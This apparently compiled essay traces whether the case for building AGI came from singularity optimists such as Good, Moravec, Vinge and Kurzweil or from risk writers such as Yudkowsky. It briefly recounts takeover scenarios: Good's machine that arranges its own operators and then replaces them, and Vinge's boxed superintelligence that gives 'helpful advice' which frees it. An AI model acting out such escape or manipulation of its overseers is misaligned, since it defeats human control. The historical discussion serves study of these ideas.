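# Did the case for building AGI come from singularity optimists or from AI-risk writers?

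## The dispute and how recruitment could be shown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Building it is the stated goal of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the best-funded AI developers. Most of their founders and first funders were persuaded that AGI was worth pursuing when it was still slightly embarrassing to talk about.

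The case for building AGI has two main candidate sources. Optimist writing, whose best-known author is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, mainly presents superhuman AI as a good that people should pursue. Cautionary writing, which most readers associate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mainly presents it as a danger that people must avoid or control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prompted the dispute in February 2023 when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot. Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find money and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The philosopher Émile Torres quoted this the following year in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*.

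The answer matters for decisions about future warnings as well as for assigning credit and blame. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people who once convinced software entrepreneurs of AI's importance are now convincing governments, and that the United States will respond by developing the technology for military use. If warnings recruit builders, that is a reason to be careful about issuing them, but a much weaker one if the builders would have come anyway.

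### Terms, and the message in question

AGI has no agreed technical definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, requires only the real-time cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists these with two other definitions, and each of the four describes a different machine. Landau-Taylor finds an even wider range, from an effectively omniscient computer to chatbots that usually get their facts right. So two founders who both set out to build "AGI" may have had rather different goals.

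Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine". The singularity is the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. Torres uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that redesigns itself into a superintelligence over weeks, days or even minutes. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley named it in 1957. The Extropians were an optimistic transhumanist circle, organised from 1988. Their mailing list in the 1990s included people who later became figures on both sides of the present argument. One Extropian, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who expects the singularity and wants to bring it about.

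The belief that draws people into this work, the prize message, is that AGI is feasible, near, and more valuable than any other technology. Altman has asserted all three. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and his suggestion that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. On value, Globaia quotes his forecast of "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out".

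A person can accept one part of the case for building AGI and reject the others. Someone who thinks AGI is feasible but a century away has no reason to raise money for it this year, and a person who expects it soon but doesn't think it especially valuable might sensibly work on something else.

The division also shows how a warning could recruit people to build AGI. On Landau-Taylor's account, the risk writers spread the belief that superintelligence is "achievable and supremely powerful". "Achievable" is the feasibility claim, while "supremely powerful" falls a little short of the value claim, since power is worth having only to somebody who expects to control it. The risk writers also supply the missing step. As Landau-Taylor summarises their view, a superintelligence whose goals matched human values exactly could build a world better than our most optimistic hopes, but matching them (the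 problem now called alignment) is extremely hard. An ambitious engineer can read that as a reason to try to solve alignment and build the superintelligence.

The cautionary case helps a recruiter least in arguing that AGI is near. Landau-Taylor observes that the movement's leading thinkers were never strongly committed to short timelines, and that the confident dates came from their followers. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045.

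### Three positions

Torres argued in Salon in June 2024 that nobody has done more to start the AGI race than the people who warn against it. The argument rests on several kinds of evidence, some better than others.

The best evidence of recruitment concerns money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century. He invested early in DeepMind and in 2021 led the $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started. According to Torres, Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn of the danger. Tallinn read the posts before he funded the companies, which is the order recruitment would require.

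Yudkowsky also helped create several meeting places. He co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012, where DeepMind's founders met their first investor. He also created the SL4 mailing list in 2001 and the discussion site LessWrong around 2009, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, took part in both. These links show contact, but it is less clear that they show the influence of cautionary writing in particular, because Yudkowsky's co-founders at the Summit were the investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the most famous optimist.

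The weakest evidence is quotations in which founders express fear of AGI. Legg called AGI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind. Elon Musk called it the biggest existential threat, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, said that an AGI could destroy humanity. These remarks show that founders of AGI companies worried about AGI, but not that worry led any of them to found a company.

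Torres concludes from this that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race at all. Torres also makes a more careful claim about DeepMind, that the company might not have got started, or not when it did. This second claim is much easier to defend.

Torres also makes the comparison too easy to win by setting the doomers against the "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster and now often use the label e/acc. Globaia's timeline places e/acc in 2023 and describes it as a new variant, so it could hardly have inspired DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015. The serious rivals for the credit are Kurzweil and the older singularity writers, but Torres never compares their influence with Yudkowsky's.

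Landau-Taylor reaches much the same verdict as Torres from a different political direction. Landau-Taylor reports that from 2015 to 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and came to rank AI risk among its chief causes) invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at its conferences. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading figures in 2013, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether their publicity might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. By this account, both thought it entirely plausible. This is evidence that the risk writers could foresee the effect, but it doesn't establish that the effect occurred or how large it was.

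The charge has since become familiar. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, the podcast host Gregory repeats it in one sentence and adds little evidence. Some effective altruists also take it seriously. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj suspects that the movement helped to build what it was trying to control, but concedes that all of it might have happened anyway.

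The opposing position starts from that concession. The personal blog try·st·imu·li answers Torres by name. Its author accepts that the risk writers had the connections Torres lists, but objects that Torres never imagines a world without those writers. The author argues that the idea of AGI was widespread decades earlier and that people generally thought of it as a good thing. Other evidence fits this account. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were projecting when computers would match the human brain. Philosophy students learned the Turing test in their first year, Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion made the evening news, and thinking machines were a staple of film. On this view, once neural networks began to improve, somebody would have tried to make them general. Without Yudkowsky, the companies would have had other names and founders, and perhaps arrived a little later.

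This account explains well how people came to know of the idea, but it doesn't fully explain why a few of them acted on it. Hundreds of millions of people saw films about intelligent machines, and very few founded AI laboratories. Nor was the idea respectable within the field. Globaia notes that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for decades after early promises failed, and that contributors to the first book on AGI, in 2007, described general intelligence as an unpopular subject. Popular culture alone probably could not have turned a familiar science fiction idea into a plan that a sensible investor might back, but Kurzweil's charts or Yudkowsky's essays could have.

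A third position questions the choice between optimists and risk writers. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should dominate our moral priorities). Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which opens with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argue in the paper that a single tradition with roots in eugenics made it one, and that both optimists and doomers belong to that tradition.

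Much of the evidence is that the same people appear in both camps. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote *Superintelligence*, the most influential book about AI risk. Globaia's summary lists Yudkowsky as an Extropian, a singularitarian and a rationalist. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and backed DeepMind. The two camps also share a picture of the future, in which utopia is the reason to build AGI and the threat of apocalypse is the reason to trust only the right people to build it. Farrell (2025) gives an example in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book on Silicon Valley. Becker reports that Yudkowsky, the arch-pessimist, has ambitions for humanity that include perfect health and immortality.

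Other writers find a similar lineage without using the acronym. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, traces one line of descent from John von Neumann and Good through Yudkowsky to Bostrom. But Brennan criticizes the acronym in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describing the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and questioning whether the label is informative.

If Gebru and Torres are right that there was only one side, the question of which camp did the recruiting is partly ill-posed. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether Thiel's money came from the optimist side or the cautionary side. It is also not obvious how Torres can reconcile this view with the argument in Salon that the doomers did more than anyone else, since that argument requires treating the doomers as a distinct group.

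But recruitment depends on what readers took from the texts, and the thesis covers only where the writers came from. Two authors can share a mailing list, a patron and a vision of paradise, yet publish books that push the same reader in different directions. The question can still be asked about particular texts and people.

### What would count as recruitment

A text can influence someone who ends up in the AGI business in at least four ways. It can give them the idea, lead them to choose AI as a career, move them to start or fund a company, or shape how they run a company that already exists. A text's recruiting effect is how much it raises the chance that a reader builds, joins or funds an AGI project, which covers the second and third of these. People normally need to have the idea first, but a great many have had it without acting on it.

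Writers on all sides fail to keep these effects separate. Altman's tweet combines the effect on ideas (people became interested) with the effect on companies (DeepMind's money, OpenAI's founding). Landau-Taylor's pipeline is about careers. Torres cites a newspaper's judgement that no major lab embodies the ethos of effective altruism as fully as Anthropic, which bears mostly on how the company operates. Henryaj's best examples are about technical work. Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped to invent a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. They meant it as a safety technique, and it proved essential to making chatbots useful. That may well have sped up AI, but it did so through skilled engineering, which didn't require a warning to have recruited anyone.

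Different authors can also influence the same person at different steps. A teenager who gets the idea of AGI from Kurzweil may found a company twenty years later because of Bostrom, so each camp can claim the founder with some justification. Influence can also be mediated, as when an optimist's text shapes a risk writer who later persuades a founder. Both writers then belong in the explanation.

Four questions help to keep the cases straight.

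1. What did the person read or hear?
2. When?
3. What did that text say at that date?
4. What would the person probably have done otherwise?

The first requires a particular book, essay or talk, since moving in the same circles as an author is weak evidence of having been persuaded by them. Two months before Altman's tribute, Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so any influence he had on Altman presumably came through his writing or through other people.

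Checking dates rules out many proposed influences. A warning that a founder issued after starting the company cannot have led to its founding. If the warning repeats an older conviction, that conviction needs to be dated.

The third question matters because authors change their minds. Torres cites the SL4 mailing list as an example of the leading doomer promoting AGI. But in 2001 the list was advertised as a place to discuss, among other things, "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Any effect it had on readers that year was an effect of optimist writing, and it is a mistake to classify it as cautionary because of its founder's later beliefs.

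The last question is hard because it relies on the but-for test, under which something counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test misleads when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a founder had absorbed the ideas of both Kurzweil and Bostrom, and either alone could have persuaded them. The founder would still have gone ahead if one of the two had been missing, so the test counts neither as a cause. Such a case is overdetermined, and the sensible conclusion is that each was sufficient. It is also possible that neither mattered. O'Sullivan thinks the talk of saving humanity is really about profit. If so, founders who cite Bostrom are giving a respectable reason for something they wanted to do anyway.

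People's own accounts cannot settle whether a text recruited them, because people cannot reliably say what they would have done without reading it. What they were doing before they read it is better evidence. Someone who was already working on machine intelligence before reading Yudkowsky probably did not need recruiting, though they might still have needed an investor.

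## What Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil promised, and what they warned of

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre where early computers helped to defeat Germany. Two decades later, he gave human survival as a reason to build a far more capable machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

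Good's paper already contains most of the prize message and a fair amount of the warning. Much the same is true of the work of Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the three later writers whom people usually class with Good as singularity optimists. This makes it hard to credit the optimists with the enthusiasm and the risk writers with the fear.

### Good and the last invention

Good's argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion" goes like this:

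1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. Machine intelligence would then run away from ours and leave it far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, since we would need the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it.

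The weak point in the argument is the move from step 3 to step 4. Better designers produce an explosion only if their ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he did not discuss diminishing returns.

Good discussed why anyone would build the first machine. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

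He then took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million to build it. On these figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

This is the value claim in nearly its purest form, but Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. If the machine's value might be minus one megakeynes, the same arithmetic could equally justify spending the money on stopping the project.

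Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, most likely with a very large artificial neural network. He expected that nobody would have a design "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He was wrong about the date, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made a similar mistake. Open Philanthropy (2016) recounts a talk in which Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

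Good's paper taken alone suggests that he was an optimist, but his other writings make this less clear. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about danger from AI, quotes a 1959 report in which Good had already described the intelligence explosion. He thought then that it might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he proposed an association to consider the implications and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also said that we could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

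In 1998, near the end of his life, Good wrote a biographical note to accompany an award. Barrat describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a 2013 book. Writing about himself in the third person, Good quoted his old opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared us to lemmings.

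Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, and he treats the note as a reversal. I think the earlier passages point to a smaller change. Good had believed since at least 1959 that extinction was possible, and by 1998 he thought it likely.

The note cannot have discouraged many builders. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat believes that only Good's assistant knew it existed. DeepMind was already three years old when Barrat published it. Before then, readers had the 1965 paper, or more often one paragraph of it. Barrat complains that people who quote that paragraph usually leave out the opening line about survival and the condition about docility.

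### Moravec and the price of a brain

Good guessed at a date. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated one.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted machines equivalent to humans within forty years. He started with the retina, whose circuits scientists understood better than any other major circuit in the nervous system. Computer vision programs already detected edges and motion in roughly the way a retina does, and he estimated that matching a human retina would take about a billion computations per second, the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Crays. He then extended the historical trend in computing power to estimate when machines that powerful would become affordable.

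He held to roughly this date for the next decade. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, on a website of Kurzweil's writings and related work, estimates that a human brain needs about 100 trillion instructions per second and that personal computers in 1999 fell short by a factor of a million. Closing that gap takes about twenty doublings, or twenty years at one doubling a year and thirty at one every eighteen months.

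The estimate for the brain in that essay is ten times the 1988 figure, yet the predicted date hardly changes, because a tenfold error adds only three or four doublings. The method was so persuasive because a sceptic could severely dispute the neuroscience and still get a date in the first half of the century.

Moravec got from a date for the hardware to a date for the intelligence by observing that AI programs tend to improve at the rate that researchers get faster computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) used the same idea to predict that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the coming decade should allow robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. If the observation is wrong, we can use the extrapolation to estimate when we could afford a brain-sized computer, but not when we would know how to program it.

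In a passage from *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He then asked why we should rush towards them, and answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that some catastrophe, such as a deadly virus or an asteroid, will come sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture has a better chance of coping with it.

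This resembles Good's opening sentence, but Moravec meant something different by survival. He expected the machines to evolve on their own and make human beings extinct in our present form. The pessimists also expected biological humans to die out, but Moravec thought this was the best outcome we could hope for. Individuals might take part by moving their minds from brains into machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, understandably thought the book dangerous.

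### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

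Vinge based the date largely on the trend in computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. The two forecasts are therefore not independent, since both rest mostly on Moravec's curve.

Vinge expected a break in history by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace us roughly as we outpaced the animals. Vinge thought that Good had understood this runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

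Much of Vinge's paper concerns whether we can avoid the singularity. He allowed that it might be impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines. Some researchers also suspected that single neurons do far more computing than Moravec assumed. If so, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might stall before closing the gap.

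But Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first. He also doubted that containment, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed, would work. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have nearly two years to think for every minute of theirs, and would sooner or later come up with helpful advice that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

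Vinge thought people might still be able to influence how the singularity begins. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He recommended more work on what he called intelligence amplification: better interfaces and closer teamwork between people and computers, such as chess tournaments for mixed teams. He had hoped this would prove clearly safer than AI, but admitted he could not show that it was.

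Vinge warned that the singularity could cause human extinction, and he thought other outcomes might be worse. He also thought it could make people immortal if it went well, but he found that unsettling too, because a mind that grows for long enough may have little in common with the person it used to be.

Vinge did not urge anybody to build a superhuman AI, but his argument could give an ambitious reader a reason to try. If the machine is coming whatever we do, bans only change who gets it, and the starting conditions matter, then it makes sense to want to be involved from the start. This reasoning depends on the claim that restraint is futile, which Vinge supported with little more than the observation that the incentives are strong. Bill Joy later cited a counterexample, the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, though he conceded that technologies with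 large commercial markets would be much harder to give up.

### Kurzweil's curves and his chapters on peril

Ray Kurzweil generalized Moravec's method. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that computing had grown exponentially cheaper for a century, through several changes of technology, and that the trend would therefore outlast the silicon chip. He called this the law of accelerating returns. In the first book he expected a thousand-dollar computer to match the brain by about 2020. In the second he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

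Kurzweil promised that people would merge with their machines, defeat disease and ageing, and live more or less as long as they liked. His promise was the most personal of those considered here, because he offered survival to individual readers, whereas Good offered it to the species and Moravec to the culture.

Kurzweil's forecasts also suited people who start companies. He has said that he began tracking technological trends to time his own inventions, and founders and investors can use his dated forecasts the same way. But a forecast that the singularity will arrive on schedule, following a law of technological progress, doesn't give any particular reader a duty to bring it about.

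Kurzweil discussed the dangers in both books. In the 1999 book he reprinted a long passage on how people might drift into complete dependence on machines, and revealed only on the following page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. In the 2005 book he gave a full chapter to the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He opposed broad bans because he thought they would forfeit the benefits and drive the work underground, and he preferred narrow restrictions and faster work on defences. He also conceded that no technical safeguard could give absolute protection against something more intelligent than us.

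Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and remarking that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Those odds allow for a 49% chance of failure, and Joy sets them beside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. Kurzweil differs from the risk writers mainly in what he thought we should do about the danger and in how much he wrote about the benefits.

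### Who warned first

The dates do not show whether optimists or worriers had the idea of superhuman machines first, which makes it harder to say which group depended on the other.

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world, and he proposed destroying all of them, as Muehlhauser notes. Turing (1951) cited Butler in support of a similar prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio. He thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

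Calling this a warning is a little generous, because Turing did not recommend doing anything about it. The social problem he discussed was that intellectuals would fear for their jobs, and he cheerfully suggested that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warned that machines could escape our effective control without being more intelligent than us, because they act faster than we can understand what they are doing. His argument began from a draughts program that could already learn to beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction.

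Wiener gave two examples of how this might go wrong. A factory programmed to maximise its output of bottles might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before anyone thought to stop it. A machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. He described something very close to the alignment problem when he wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

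Turing's talk and Wiener's article both came before Good's 1965 paper. But Good's report offering a choice between utopia and extermination came out in 1959, the same year Wiener gave the lecture that became his article. At that time, the same writer sometimes presented both the hopeful and the fearful versions of the idea.

Forty years later, the optimist Kurzweil influenced a critic, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard a strong argument that such robots were possible in the near term. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, and Joy felt sure that it understated the danger. He then read Moravec's later book *Robot*, in which Moravec predicted that superior machines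 would drive biological humans to extinction, as northern mammals had once displaced the marsupials of South America.

Kurzweil and Moravec persuaded Joy that intelligent machines were feasible and might arrive by 2030. They presented these machines as a prize worth pursuing, but Joy concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

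Kurzweil's scenario alarmed Joy but not Danny Hillis, a fellow computer designer who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss it with Hillis, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them.

Joy read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, enjoyed its account of the wonders of nanotechnology, and came away feeling calm about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He is only one reader, but his experience is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a chapter on dangers does much to offset several chapters on benefits.

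Historians of AI safety also trace the field partly to some of the optimists. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* includes Vinge and Kurzweil in the speculative beginnings of alignment work, but reports that the astronomer Martin Rees put them at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

### How the texts compare

The table covers the three parts of the prize message, the danger, and whether the author urged readers to build.

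| Text | Feasible? | Near? | Vastly valuable? | Vastly dangerous? | Urges building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | No date | Not argued | Machines take control | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | In part; brains stay ahead at some level for a long time | No date | Not argued | Yes | No |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | Probably by 2000 | Yes, but "the sign is uncertain" | Possibly | Yes |
| Moravec, 1988 | Yes | By about 2028 | Yes, for the culture | Yes, for biological humans | Yes |
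| Vinge, 1993 | Probably | 2005 to 2030 | Possibly | Yes | No, but thinks it unstoppable |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Yes | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity | Yes | Yes, but better than even odds | Mostly predicts it; opposes broad bans |
| Joy, 2000 | Yes | By about 2030 | Great promise | Yes | No, urges giving it up |

Kurzweil fits the label "optimist" best, despite the odds he gave. Good fit it in 1965, when he told readers that their survival depended on the machine, but by 1998 he no longer fit it at all. Moravec is an optimist only if we count our replacement as a success. Vinge mentioned his own "rampant technological optimism", but he also wished he could view these events from a thousand years away, and his paper is at least as much a warning as a promise.

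All four wrote that superhuman machines might end the human race or the human era. A founder who says the same about AGI could have learned it from any of them, so the fear alone is not evidence that Yudkowsky or Bostrom persuaded the founder.

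## Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote on both sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, but for roughly his first six years as a writer, he wanted people to build it as fast as they could. Someone who read him in 1999 got very different advice from someone who read him in 2009, so showing that a founder read him isn't enough without showing when.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is unusually well documented. He argued on public mailing lists whose archives survive, and in 2008 he published a series of essays about his early mistakes. The essays are candid, but he wrote them about six years after the last events they describe, so the mailing lists are more reliable where the two conflict.

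### A convert of Vinge's

Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and grew up reading science fiction and *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about people who hoped to escape human limits. He wanted to upload his mind, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he read in Vernor Vinge's *True Names* that history would reach a singularity beyond which we could no longer understand the world. Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians' mailing list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he first thought Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work.

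A few months later he wrote an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced it to the same list that November, when he was seventeen (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). Its "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The evidence that Vinge recruited Yudkowsky is very clear. We know which text Yudkowsky read, roughly when he read it and what it said. We also have some idea of what he would have done otherwise, since he had planned from the age of eleven to work on nanotechnology. Vinge is therefore partly responsible for whatever Yudkowsky later persuaded other people to do.

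Yudkowsky saw no danger in speed because he thought a very intelligent machine would be good. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he traces this belief to arguments with his parents, who told him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. Because he had worked out his own moral code by thinking hard, and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee, he inferred that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows at most that ethics requires some intelligence, since a clever person can understand the prisoner's dilemma and still cheat.

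He also argued that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence would understand it better than we do and act on it. If life has no meaning, nothing would be right or wrong, so our plans could ignore that case. He later realized that he had wrongly assumed an argument could compel any possible mind to accept whatever is right.

By September 1998, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that good machines would spare us. In the same message about Vinge, he wrote that he was still sure the "Powers" would be ethical, but that they might take us apart for spare atoms, perhaps simply for efficiency. He did not think this was a reason to slow down. He pointed out that every earlier generation had died, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He said his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities varied anywhere between 0% and 90%.

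At eighteen, Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence might kill everyone and still wanted to hasten its arrival. His position was close to Moravec's, and it shows that someone can take the danger seriously without becoming cautious. Since he already thought AI might be fatal, his later change of mind must have been about something else.

### An institute to build it

Yudkowsky soon followed his slogans with a plan. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies and resources that people would need to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. He posted the first full version to the Extropians mailing list and two others on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He wanted an open-source Manhattan Project that would try every promising method at once, and he would have welcomed any superintelligence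 it produced.

That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who had known him for several years on the Extropians' list, provided the money. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI (2024) states that it originally set out to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as it could, because its founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. MIRI now campaigns for a halt, so it has no obvious reason to invent this history.

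Atkins's support soon gave Yudkowsky his first serious doubt. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, describes how it arose:

1. He thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, if anything was right at all. It followed that nobody could have a good reason to oppose the project.
2. He then realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless.
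3. Those people would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their preference.
4. Atkins was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take money from someone who would regret having given it.

Yudkowsky therefore began to think about how to write a fallback morality into the machine, which he regarded as a small repair to a sound plan. He believes his reasons for starting mattered much less than starting, because he then had to work out in detail, for the first time, how a machine could have any morality at all.

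In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) asked whether a machine at least as intelligent as a human would be helpful or hostile, and described the design features that would make it benevolent. Yudkowsky still expected to start programming as soon as the institute could afford it. A month later, the institute formally launched work on Flare, a programming language intended for building the AI. *Creating Friendly AI* is hard to classify because it is an early technical work on what we now call alignment, but Yudkowsky wrote it as part of a plan to build a superhuman AI.

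### Kurzweil as a man with an idea

A year later, Yudkowsky explained how he differed from Kurzweil, the most famous singularity writer. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had defended Kurzweil on Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list as someone who helped people understand the singularity and probably wanted to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil wanted only to predict it and had reacted with "blank incomprehension" whenever Yudkowsky raised the possibility of influencing it.

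Yudkowsky thought this was because Kurzweil won his argument when an audience agreed that the singularity would happen. Admitting that people could make it come sooner or go better would also mean admitting that it might come late or go badly, which would make the forecast look less certain. Yudkowsky thought the same pressure led Kurzweil to always describe building AI by copying the brain, because it is easier to argue on television that engineers could copy a brain than that they could understand intelligence.

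Yudkowsky found two of Kurzweil's remarks especially bizarre. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but did not expect the singularity to start tearing "the fabric of human understanding" before 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why machines that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that such machines were another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary technological progress, with superintelligent machines as one of its products.

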